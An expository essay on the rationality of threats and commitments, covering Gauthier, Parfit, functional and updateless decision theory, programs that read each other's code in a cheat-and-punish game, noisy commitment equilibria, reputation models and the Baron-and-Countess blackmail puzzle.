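Under the expected-benefit version, the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later moved to the overall-benefit version, under which the threat-ignorer can hand over the coconut because he has learned that his disposition is about to ruin his life.

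Parfit responds with a variant of the story in which being a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm overall, so under the principle it is still rational for him to die for a coconut, minutes before his rescue. The present-benefit version avoids this result, but it undermines Gauthier's case for keeping promises, which was his main concern. Being trustworthy helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but once the other side has done its part, they may do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break the promise.

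The three versions also give B different advice. The last column of the table supposes that B's disposition to punish has already deterred an earlier opponent, who would otherwise have cheated B in the same way:

| Version of the principle | If B meets only A | If B has already deterred another opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Punish | Punish |
| Overall benefit | Relent | Punish |
| Present benefit | Relent | Relent |

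In the last column, a punishing B gets 0 from the first opponent and −4 from A. If it had always been disposed to relent, it would have got −3 from each, or −6 in total. Being a punisher has therefore benefited B overall, even though it no longer does.

The overall-benefit version matters most for a B that has misjudged A. B became a punisher because it believed this would stop A from cheating. If A cheats anyway, B learns that this belief was false, and the principle releases it from its commitment. In a one-shot game, this happens whenever A cheats, which is the only situation where B would have to punish. A B that follows this principle therefore never punishes, and if A can read B's code, it will see this and cheat.

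Parfit gives another example, Schelling's Case, to show how much Gauthier's view would allow. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, so the man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them would still be rational because the act comes from a useful disposition.

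Gauthier also argued that the ordinary theory of self-interest supports his own theory, because it would be in people's interests to believe his. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two are incompatible, and if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendations are no evidence for anything. By the same reasoning, even if agents who update on certain evidence would rewrite themselves to stop, as Yudkowsky argued in 2009, this doesn't show that updating is a mistake.

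### Gauthier's retreat

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up his defence of one-off threats but still defends assurances. In his example, one farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the first harvest only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return. The farmer is about to move to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning the help once he has received it. But he is still better off making and honouring the assurance than harvesting alone.

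Gauthier therefore proposes that it is rational to carry out a commitment if the agent expects to do better than if it had never made one. The farmer's assurance passes this test, but B's threat fails because B gets −4 by punishing and would have got −3 if it had made no threat and A had cheated. Since a rational agent can't sincerely intend to do what it expects to be irrational, B can't sincerely threaten A. Gauthier's view of what a rational agent can intend is now much the same as Kavka's.

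He gives a good reason for treating the two kinds of commitment differently. By the time the farmer has to return the neighbour's help, the farmer's assurance has worked, whereas by the time B has to punish, it has learned that its threat failed. B may have been right to expect success, and may even have thought failure quite likely, but carrying out the threat would still mean ignoring what it now knows. This directly rejects Gauthier's earlier view, on which the agent only had to check that its original decision had been reasonable.

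Threats can still be rational as part of a wider policy. Gauthier gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it gains, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. The firm is like the B in the table that has already deterred another opponent. The exception is what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic" threat, where the loss from carrying it out would outweigh everything the policy had gained. If punishing A left B with −100, having once avoided a loss of 3 wouldn't justify it. If B meets only one opponent, it has no earlier gains to count.

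MacIntosh (2013) objects in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that the new theory exposes agents to guaranteed disasters in order to protect them from unlikely ones. In the earlier example, where the threat would have reduced the chance of cheating to 10 per cent, B now accepts a guaranteed payoff of −3 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of −4. This is a strange result for a theory that judges ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent's aims.

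MacIntosh also argues that the theory gives contradictory advice. Before A moves, B could arrange to be reprogrammed to want to punish cheaters. The theory recommends this because it would benefit B, but also forbids it because it would give B an intention that the theory counts as irrational. Parfit's position avoids the contradiction because he thinks it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

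MacIntosh argues that Vorobej's objection also applies to assurances. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would do best to form a new intention not to return the favour. As long as his desires stay the same, he will have reason to adopt whatever intention best satisfies them at each moment. MacIntosh concludes that the agent has to change its desires. If B came to value punishing a cheater at 2, punishing would give it −2 and relenting −3, so even a CDT agent would punish. It would also have no reason to change back after A had cheated, because it would now want to punish. Judged by B's original desires, though, carrying out the threat would still give it −4.

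### Policies of an algorithm

As Schwarz notes in *On Functional Decision Theory*, Gauthier's 1984 theory closely resembles functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An agent using FDT considers what would happen if FDT recommended each option in its situation, including the effects of others having predicted that recommendation. UDT also resembles Gauthier's theory. All three theories can recommend an act that makes things worse at the time if the agent does better overall by being predictable in that way.

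But Gauthier's theory concerns a person who acquires a disposition at a particular time and may later wonder whether to keep it, which is why Vorobej's objection is so hard for him to answer. FDT and UDT concern the output of an algorithm, which needn't have been chosen earlier. If B would change its mind after A cheated, then its output on the input "A has cheated" is "relent". An A that runs B's program will find this out, so B can't get the benefit of being a punisher and then relent.

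This also weakens the comparison with Schelling's Case. The robber would have left even if the man had managed not to burn his manuscripts, because the drug had already convinced him. But an A that predicts accurately holds back only because B really would punish, so the punishment can't be treated as a mere side effect of B's disposition.

However, this reply works best before A moves. Once B is sure that A has really cheated, it knows that its readiness to punish didn't deter this A, and Gauthier's 1994 argument applies. UDT can still recommend punishing because it evaluates the policy by what B knew before the meeting. In his earlier work, Gauthier likewise judged an act by the reasons for the original decision, but UDT makes this a rule for every observation.

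FDT and UDT can also take account of more than one agent's dispositions. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children, who is certain that having them would make his life miserable but thinks his father faced the same choice and used FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather have a miserable life than none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless and have a better life. Gauthier's theory wouldn't support having children on these grounds, since the man's own disposition had no effect on his father.

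### Better off, but choosing badly?

Schwarz's main objection is that an agent can benefit from having a disposition and still choose badly by acting on it. He imagines a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer predicts very well, but not infallibly, who will pay, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't change that. He admits that he can't prove this from premises that people who disagree with him also accept.

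Defenders of FDT reply that its users do better. Schwarz thinks this depends on which agents we compare. Suppose A meets 100 punishers and 100 relenters, misreads one of each, and otherwise responds correctly:

| | Punishers | Relenters |
|---|---|---|
| Number that A cheats | 1 | 99 |
| Total payoff of all 100 | −4 | −297 |
| Payoff of each one that A cheats | −4 | −3 |

Punishers do far better as a group, but a punisher that A has cheated does worse than a relenter that A has cheated. Schwarz thinks we should compare how agents do when they face the same choice, however they came to face it. A commenter on his post replied that this gives too much weight to unlikely situations. The situations in which FDT's users do worse generally can't happen if the predictor is perfect, and if it is only very good, they are rarer than the ones in which FDT's users do better.

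The numbers can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept them. They show that B's author should prefer a punisher if B will meet these opponents. Schwarz accepts that an engineer choosing a decision rule should consider which situations it will lead to, but adds that this wouldn't always favour FDT, since someone might set out to punish agents that use it.

Schwarz himself suggests building a successful agent by using CDT and changing what the agent cares about. An agent with "a vengeful streak" would rather ruin itself along with a blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers have reason to leave it alone. MacIntosh's proposal is similar, but Schwarz is describing how a designer or evolution might shape an agent's desires, while MacIntosh thinks rationality can require an agent to revise them.

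### What the answer changes for A and B

If A can read B's code, it needs to know whether B would punish, not whether punishing would be rational. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit could all advise B's author to submit a program that punishes, even though they think the punishment itself would be wrong or irrational. Whether punishing is rational matters more if A can't read the code and knows only that B is rational. A will then cheat if Lewis and Parfit are right, and leave B alone if Gauthier was right in 1984.

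The question also matters if B has no chance to change itself before A moves. On Parfit's view, a rational B then gets −3, while an irrational one that punishes gets 0. Parfit doesn't regard this as an objection, because he thinks any good theory should accept that irrational agents sometimes do better.

The answer may also depend on whether B was wrong about A or only unlucky. As MacIntosh interprets Gauthier's 1984 theory, an agent should carry out a failed threat if it still thinks it was right about the odds, but not if it learns that the threat could never have made the other side less likely to attack. This seems to separate uncertainty from error. On this reading, B should punish if it correctly judged that the threat had a 10 per cent chance of failing, but relent if it thought it could deter a program that in fact always cheats.

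This distinction is hard to maintain when A is a deterministic program. If such a program cheats a punisher, it was always going to. The 10 per cent chance reflected B's ignorance about which program A was running, not randomness in A. If B relents whenever it learns that its threat could never have worked, it will relent every time a deterministic A cheats, and A can find this out by reading B's code. To keep its threat credible, B has to judge the odds by what it knew before the meeting, as it would under UDT. B can still exempt programs if it can show that they would cheat regardless of the threat, but that exemption is part of the policy A reads.

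## How reliable must prediction be for the threat to work?

A policy of punishing protects B only if A can tell a punisher from a relenter. If A's predictions are unreliable, A will sometimes cheat a punisher. B must then weigh the cheating its threat prevents against the punishments B will have to carry out.

### B's break-even points

Suppose A predicts B's policy correctly with probability p, whichever policy B has, and cheats only if it predicts that B will relent. If B's policy is to punish, B gets 0 when A predicts correctly and −4 when A is wrong, so B's expected payoff is −4(1 − p). If B's policy is to relent, B gets −3 when A predicts correctly and 0 when A is wrong, so B's expected payoff is −3p. The policy of punishing is therefore better when p is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If A is right 80 per cent of the time, B's expected payoff is −0.8 with a policy of punishing and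 −2.4 with a policy of relenting.

A only has to predict slightly better than chance because punishing lowers B's payoff only a little. If cheating lowers B's payoff by L and punishing lowers it by a further c, the accuracy A needs is (L + c)/(2L + c), which falls towards 1/2 as c gets smaller. If punishing lowered B's payoff by 27 instead of 1, A would need an accuracy of about 91 per cent.

Now suppose that A predicts perfectly but cheats regardless with probability e, perhaps because of a fault or because its author wrote it that way. A punisher's expected payoff is −4e, while a relenter gets −3 because A always cheats it. Punishing is better as long as e is below 3/4, so B should keep its threat even if the threat will fail 70% of the time.

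Both results follow from the same rule, that punishing is the better policy if A is less than three-quarters as likely to cheat a punisher as to cheat a relenter. For an A with both defects, this means p must be above 59 per cent if e is 10 per cent, and above 71 per cent if e is 50 per cent.

A's overall success rate can be misleading. Suppose 99 out of 100 Bs relent, and A predicts "relent" every time without reading anything. A is right 99 per cent of the time, but it still cheats the one B that punishes, and punishing only lowers that B's payoff by another 1. B benefits from punishing only if A would have predicted differently had B been a relenter.

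All these figures compare policies from B's position before A moves, as UDT does.

### Translucent agents

Gauthier dealt with a similar problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He called people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

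Gauthier asked when constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers in a population that contains both. In his example, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Two constrained maximisers who recognise each other cooperate, and each gains 1/3 compared with mutual defection. A constrained maximiser who mistakes a straightforward maximiser for another constrained maximiser loses 1/3, and the exploiter gains 2/3.

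Constrained maximisers do better when the chance of mutual recognition is more than (s + 1)/s times the chance of exploitation, where s is their share of the population. Recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation if they make up half the population, and more than 11 times as likely if they make up a tenth, because they then have few partners to cooperate with and many opponents who might exploit them.

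Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines this argument to allow for accidental exploitation, but doubts that it shows constrained maximisation to be a rational strategic choice. He suggests that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. B's threshold of 4/7 could be limited in the same way, since it assumes that A simply acts on its prediction, while a rational A would also consider how far to trust that prediction.

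### When A doubts its own prediction

A does better to cheat if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 2/5. Suppose that before reading B's code, A thinks that B punishes with probability r. A's reading of code is 80 per cent accurate, and after reading B's code it predicts that B will relent. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B will still punish is 0.2r/(0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)).

If r was 0.5, this probability is 0.2, so A cheats. If r was 0.9, it is about 0.69, so A leaves B alone. In the second case, A thinks it is more likely to have misread a punisher than to have met a relenter.

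A's uncertainty can therefore deter it even when B really would relent. B's own policy does nothing here, because A leaves B alone whatever the reading suggests. B is benefiting from A's belief that most programs like it punish, and from A's inability to pick out the exceptions. A better reader would cheat it. The table shows how accurate A's reading must be to change what A does:

| A's initial estimate that B punishes | Accuracy needed for a prediction of "punish" to stop A cheating | Accuracy needed for a prediction of "relent" to make A cheat |
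|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | any |
| 10% | 85.7% | any |
| 50% | any | 60% |
| 90% | any | 93.1% |

"Any" means any accuracy better than a coin toss. The first two rows show that 4/7 isn't always enough. If A expects only one B in ten to punish and predicts B's response with 80 per cent accuracy, it will cheat even after predicting punishment, because the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. B would then do better to relent. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, a language model correctly judged 84 per cent of obfuscated programs, which would be well above B's threshold. But if it predicted B's response to cheating with the same accuracy and expected only one B in ten to punish, it would still cheat.

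Better reading can also hurt punishers. Suppose that 90 per cent of Bs punish and A knows this. If A's readings are 80 per cent accurate, it cheats nobody. If they are 95 per cent accurate, A acts on them, and so cheats 95 per cent of the relenters and 5 per cent of the punishers. The relenters' average payoff falls from 0 to −2.85, and the punishers' from 0 to −0.2. Further gains in accuracy raise the punishers' average, which returns to 0 when A reads perfectly.

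### Does slight noise destroy the threat?

So far A's initial estimate has been an arbitrary number, but in an equilibrium it has to match what B does. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this requirement removes the advantage of moving first if the second player's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable.

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which we can read as a contest between two firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

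| | Follower yields | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, it yields to an aggressive leader and holds firm against a moderate one. The leader is therefore aggressive and gets 5 instead of 4.

Suppose that the follower sees the wrong choice 1 per cent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader is aggressive, it will dismiss any sign of moderation as an error and yield anyway. The leader could then get 6 by being moderate, so the follower would be wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, the leader is moderate and the follower does not yield, just as if they had moved at the same time.

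Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out randomised strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In that equilibrium, if the signal is 99 per cent accurate, the leader is aggressive 99 per cent of the time. The follower always yields after a signal of aggression and yields about half the time after a signal of moderation, which is just enough to make the leader indifferent between the two actions. Turocy calculates that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is at least 75 per cent accurate.

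In the cheat-and-punish game, B is the leader, its policy is the first move, and A's reading of the code is the signal. As in Bagwell's argument, an A that is certain B punishes will dismiss a reading of "relent" as an error. But B gains nothing by switching to "relent", because A won't cheat, so B gets 0 under either policy. "Punish, never cheat" therefore remains an equilibrium however noisy the signal is.

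This agrees with Bagwell's theorem. Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that the equilibria without randomising are the same with a noisy signal as with simultaneous moves, provided that the second player has a single best reply to each first move. A meets this condition, since its best reply is to cheat B if B will relent and to leave B alone if B will punish. In Bagwell's example, the theorem removes the commitment outcome because an aggressive leader would always do better by being moderate if the moves were simultaneous. The theorem doesn't remove deterrence, which is already an equilibrium when A and B choose simultaneously.

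This equilibrium still depends on B being indifferent, so, as Rasmusen's objection implies, it disappears if A occasionally cheats by mistake.

An equilibrium like van Damme and Hurkens's replaces it. Suppose A's reading is 99 per cent accurate and A cheats by mistake 1 per cent of the time. In this equilibrium, B punishes with probability 98.5 per cent. When A's reading suggests that B will relent, A deliberately cheats about once in 290 times, which is just often enough for B's expected loss from relenting to equal what B saves by not punishing A's mistakes. B's average payoff is about −0.04, so deterrence works almost perfectly.

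*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) proves that small noise usually leaves at least one subgame-perfect outcome nearly unchanged. The result assumes that payoffs have no coincidental ties, so it doesn't automatically cover a game where B gets 0 under both policies. The equilibria above therefore need a separate calculation.

"Cheat, never punish" also remains an equilibrium with noise, so A and B could still end up there. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the commitment outcome in Bagwell's game. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this kind of selection "unusual", because it rejects an equilibrium in which each player would lose by switching in favour of one in which a player could switch without losing anything. "Cheat, never punish"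 is the first kind of equilibrium and deterrence is the second, so the same objection would apply to selecting deterrence here.

The cost of reading the code raises a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first move leaves the players with the same payoffs as if nobody could observe it. If A is already certain that B punishes, A has no reason to pay to read B's code.

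But A can check at random. Suppose that reading is perfectly accurate but lowers A's payoff by 0.1, and that A again cheats by mistake 1 per cent of the time. In one equilibrium, B punishes about 95 per cent of the time, and A reads the code about once in 300 times and cheats if it finds a relenter. Otherwise A cheats only by mistake. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, reaches a similar result for contests in which the second player can give up some payoff for a more precise signal, where commitment keeps its full value in an equilibrium with randomising.

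### Reputation when there are more opponents

If B will meet other opponents later, even a small chance that it is committed to punishing can deter A. Kreps and Wilson showed this in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), as did Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982). Both papers study a monopolist who faces a series of possible entrants and has a small probability of being committed to fighting every one. An uncommitted monopolist then has a reason to fight early entrants, because later ones will think he is committed.

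The cheat-and-punish game fits Kreps and Wilson's model exactly if one B meets a series of As, each of whom knows how B treated the earlier ones. The last A refrains from cheating only if it thinks B is at least 40 per cent likely to be a committed punisher. For the second-to-last A, 16 per cent is enough. If that A cheats, an uncommitted B punishes just often enough for a punishment to raise the last A's estimate from 16 to 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of punishment is then 0.16/0.4, again 40 per cent.

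Each further opponent multiplies the required estimate by 0.4, so it is about 0.4 per cent with six opponents left and just over 1 per cent with five. If the As start out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that B is committed, B is protected from all but the last five, however long the series is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, a player who is certain that her opponent is rational may still cooperate if she thinks her opponent might believe she doubts this.

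Adolph and Wolfstetter question where the committed monopolist comes from. Milgrom and Roberts had suggested that he might have bound himself in advance, for example by building extra capacity. Adolph and Wolfstetter therefore assume that a few monopolists can commit themselves, let them choose what to commit to, and make their plans slightly hard to observe. Entrants then come into every market, and no monopolist fights them.

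The argument starts with the last market in which the committed monopolist plans to fight. Fighting there can't deter later entrants, so planning to do so is worthwhile only if it keeps this entrant out. But an uncommitted monopolist will have behaved identically until now and won't fight in this market, so the entrant still thinks a fight is unlikely and enters. The committed monopolist would do better to drop this fight from his plan, and the same argument then applies to the last remaining fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter don't allow commitments to random plans and concede that allowing them might bring back other equilibria, as in Bagwell's game.

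### Experiments with people

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. In their game, an aggressive leader earned 4.80 marks if the follower yielded and 1.60 if the follower held firm. A moderate leader earned 6.40 and 3.20, respectively. The follower did best by yielding to an aggressive leader and holding firm against a moderate one. The players were anonymous and never met the same opponent twice, so each round was a one-shot game.

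Forty students played five rounds with a perfect signal, 40 with a signal that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, and 40 with one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the noisy versions, the leaders drew numbered chips from an urn to determine whether the follower received the right signal. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Aggressive leaders in the first round | Aggressive leaders in the last round |
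|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If Bagwell's prediction were right, noise would drive the leaders towards moderation. With 10 per cent noise, most of them started out moderate, but the leaders became more aggressive as they gained experience. The followers mostly acted as if the signal were accurate. In the noisy versions, they held firm after a signal of aggression in only 16 of 212 cases, and the leaders learned to rely on this. Huck and Müller think experienced players may have been playing van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. Signals of moderation from aggressive leaders were too rare to test how followers responded to them.

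Huck and Müller attribute the lack of progress with perfect signals largely to boredom, since the game was so simple that some leaders seemed to vary their choices for the sake of it. Two followers in this group punished aggressive leaders in the second round, earning 0.80 marks instead of 2.40. One of them did so in every later round, although he never met the same leader again.

In *Noisy leadership*, Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006) used a different kind of noise, in which followers saw either the leader's exact choice or nothing. The leaders' advantage grew with the chance that followers would see their choice, but it was smaller than the theory predicts.

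In these experiments the followers observed an act, whereas *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) studied how people respond when they know their opponent's whole policy. In that study, 100 students at the University of California, Irvine played 24 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas against a robot. The robot cooperated until the student defected, then defected for the rest of that game. The students knew this rule, had to pass a quiz on it, and could see the robot's next move before choosing their own.

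Mutual cooperation earned a student 75 points a round and mutual defection 30, while defecting against a cooperating robot earned 120. After each round, the game continued with a known probability of between 10 and 70 per cent, depending on the game. Cooperating throughout was the best policy if this probability was above 50 per cent, and defecting throughout if it was below.

The students responded strongly to the threat. In the first round, they cooperated 9.5 per cent of the time when the chance of continuing was 10 per cent, and 76 per cent of the time when it was 70 per cent. Duffy and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that cooperation among inexperienced students playing each other would have risen only from 45.5 to 56 per cent. Knowing the opponent's policy evidently made the threat of punishment more effective.

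Even so, at the highest probability nearly a quarter of first choices were defections, although punishment was certain and made defecting a losing policy. Later in the games, just over half of the students made the mistake of cooperating at least once after they had defected. This could only lose them points, because the robot never cooperated again after a defection. Students who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection made this mistake less often. But they were more likely to cooperate at first and then defect, perhaps because they were trying to guess which round would be the last.

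If A cheated known punishers as often as these students defected in the 70 per cent games, B would still do much better as a known punisher, because that rate is far below 3/4. But the comparison is loose, because the students were playing a repeated game and were punished through lower earnings in later rounds. The robot's threat was also easier to believe than B's. Once a student had started defecting, the robot earned 30 points a round by defecting too and would have earned only 15 by cooperating, whereas punishing A lowers B's payoff.

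## What stops the cheater from committing to cheat whatever it predicts?

In 2009 Dai noticed that A might decide to cheat whatever it predicts B will do, expecting B to see that punishing A is pointless. The rules of the game allow this, since A can choose how to respond to B's policy just as B can choose how to respond to cheating.

Suppose each player chooses between two policies and reads the other's correctly. A can always cheat, or cheat only if B would not punish it. B can always punish cheating, or punish it only if that deters A.

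| | B punishes only if that deters A | B always punishes |
|---|---|---|
| A cheats only if B would relent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A always cheats | 2, −3 | −3, −4 |

In the top row, punishment deters A, so B would punish under either policy and A leaves B alone. In the bottom row, nothing deters A, so B does not punish under the first policy and punishes for no benefit under the second.

The payoffs are the same as in the original table, so the equilibria are too. In one, A responds to B's threat and B always punishes. In the other, A always cheats and B gives up. The theorem of Duclaux and colleagues suggests this, since it shows that the original game's equilibria remain when players choose programs. If A always cheats and B always punishes, the payoffs are still (−3, −4).

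The earlier objection to B's threat also applies here. If A's policy is already settled, "always punish" never earns B more than the other policy and sometimes earns it less. The threat helps B only if A chooses its policy in response to B's. Both players get 0 if B's policy is fixed first and A adapts, but B gets −3 if A's is fixed first and B has to adapt. Each player therefore wants the other to adapt.

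A might try something cleverer, such as cheating every B except one that always punishes. Whether this works depends on exactly when B's more flexible policy relents. If B relents towards any program that would cheat it even when it punishes, A gets 2. If B relents only towards programs that cheat everyone, it punishes this A and they clash. B could then adopt a policy that handles this kind of A, and so on. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the set of commitments that depend on other commitments as recursive and potentially infinite, and warns that players may implement such commitments in incompatible ways.

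### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, a forum post from 2010, presents a model by Yudkowsky in which one player does impose its policy on the other. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and may threaten to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing it would cost each of them 100, and paying moves 10 from her to him. The Baron acts after the Countess, so he has four possible tactics:

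| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail. He is in a similar position to B, because carrying out his threat would hurt him badly but he never has to do it. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, but this would matter only if it made the commitment harder to keep.

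The post includes a short program for each player. The Baron's program first checks the Countess's source code to confirm that she would treat his behaviour as fixed. It then runs her program on each of the four tactics to see whether she pays, and picks the tactic that earns him most. The Countess's program takes a fact about the world as its input. If this fact includes the Baron's tactic, her program uses it. Otherwise, it runs the Baron's program only until that program settles on a tactic. Either way, her program takes the tactic as given and compares paying with not paying.

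The Baron's program always supplies a tactic when it calls the Countess's, so the two don't run each other forever. Both predict correctly, but the Countess loses because only the Baron considers how his opponent would respond to each tactic he could choose. Yudkowsky called the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". A commenter reasonably objected that the advantage wasn't epistemic, since the Countess knows as much as the Baron but uses a worse decision algorithm. According to the post itself, both programs may do badly, or never finish, against other opponents.

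Two players can't both hold the Baron's position. He correctly believes that the Countess takes his tactic as fixed. If she instead chose her policy by working out how he would respond to it, he would be wrong about her. In the table of policies, B holds this position in the equilibrium without cheating, and A holds it in the other. In the clash, each player may have believed that it held the position, and both were mistaken about the other's algorithm.

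The post also gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke, who can threaten to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. This works if the Archduke has the same advantage over the Baron that the Baron has over her. One commenter thought the Archduke needed less than that, as long as the Baron knew that blackmail was no longer worthwhile and the Countess knew that he knew.

### Refusing to pay

Commenters asked why the Countess couldn't just refuse. Yudkowsky agreed that she could, and said the model showed only that a Countess designed in a particular way can be blackmailed. If the Baron knows that she will never pay, he gets −100 from blackmail and 0 from keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet and she saves 10.

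Her refusal is still risky if some Barons would go ahead regardless. Suppose every Baron would blackmail a Countess who pays. If she pays, she loses 10 each time. If she refuses, she loses 100 whenever she meets a Baron who goes ahead regardless. She should refuse if fewer than one in ten Barons would do so.

One commenter answered that whoever commits first wins, since it is too late for the Countess to commit once the Baron has. Another replied that there is no "first" for programs, because an agent's source code already determines how it will respond, and the agent can later only discover or reveal this. A third commenter predicted an arms race, in which the Countess vows to reveal the affair herself if the Baron blackmails her, he vows to blackmail her no matter what, and they continue until one backs down or both are ruined.

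Yudkowsky thought the most likely solution was to "respond to offers, not to threats", though a participant pointed out that nobody had an algorithm that reliably did this. The rule is also hard to apply to A and B, because A could describe B's policy of punishing as a threat and ignore it, and B could do the same with A's policy of cheating regardless. Parfit's threat-ignorer only wanted to be left alone, whereas A would be ignoring a threat to take 3 from B.

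A more elaborate suggestion was that the Countess should pay only those blackmailers who would have blackmailed her even if she were certain to refuse, excluding any who became that way, or were made that way, to exploit this exception. Under the equivalent policy, B would spare programs that were always going to cheat, but punish those written to cheat because their authors expected B to relent.

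In the earlier comparison, which took A's program as given, B did slightly better by sparing programs that always cheat (−0.3) than by always punishing (−0.4). Suppose instead that, regardless of B's policy, 10 per cent of authors submit a program that always cheats, and the other 90 per cent submit whichever program does best against that policy. Always punishing still gives B −0.4, because the 90 per cent submit programs that don't cheat B. But if B spares every program that always cheats, all the authors will submit one, and B gets −3.

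The more elaborate policy would bring B back to −0.3. But to use it, B has to know why A's author wrote the program, and B may not be able to tell that from the code, since two authors could submit identical programs for different reasons.

### When better prediction hurts the predictor

In 2009 Dai also posed a puzzle about a player with more computing power than its opponent. Two players with similar but not identical decision algorithms play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second player sees the first one's move before choosing. Under UDT, the second player doesn't update on that move, so it can still treat the two choices as correlated, and both may cooperate.

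If the second player can simulate the first and calculate its move exactly, it has no uncertainty about that move. Dai argued that without uncertainty, there is no correlation between the players' moves. The second player's choice then seems to have no bearing on the first player's, so the second player defects. The first player expects this and defects too, so both do worse than if they had cooperated.

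UDT was supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but it only avoids updating on observations, and here the second player learned the answer by calculating. In Dai's formulation, the "mathematical intuition subroutine" determines how much the agent calculates, and the agent can't choose how that subroutine works. Someone suggested that the first player's move might depend on the second player's, so a simulation wouldn't give a fixed answer. Dai replied that the stronger player could keep simulating until the weaker one ran out of time and had to output something. He added the puzzle to his list of unsolved problems.

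The proof-based players had a similar difficulty: B did better when only A had the extra axiom than when only B had it.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes another example, from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows little about UDT except that it predicts very well, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

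The human doesn't need a perfect predictor for this to work. Suppose he is sure to get $5 if he writes 5, but gets nothing if he writes 9 and the agent mispredicts him. Writing 9 is then better on average if the agent predicts correctly more than 5/9 of the time, or about 56 per cent.

A commenter on the post compared the human to a rock resting on the accelerator of a car in a game of Chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses, but both do much worse if neither swerves. The rock can't swerve, so a sensible opponent has to. But the commenter also noted that a player who tries to become stupid to gain this advantage has the usual difficulties of making a commitment. Yudkowsky held that more computing power should never harm a rational agent, because it can always use less. Dai answered that the opponent may not believe the agent is using less,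 and that similar opponents may decide to use less too.

Game theorists had noticed the problem earlier. In some games, a player who can foresee the opponent's choice does worse if the opponent knows about this ability, which Steven Brams called the "paradox of omniscience". Brams proposed a resolution, but *Game theory and omniscience* argues that there is no resolution in ordinary games.

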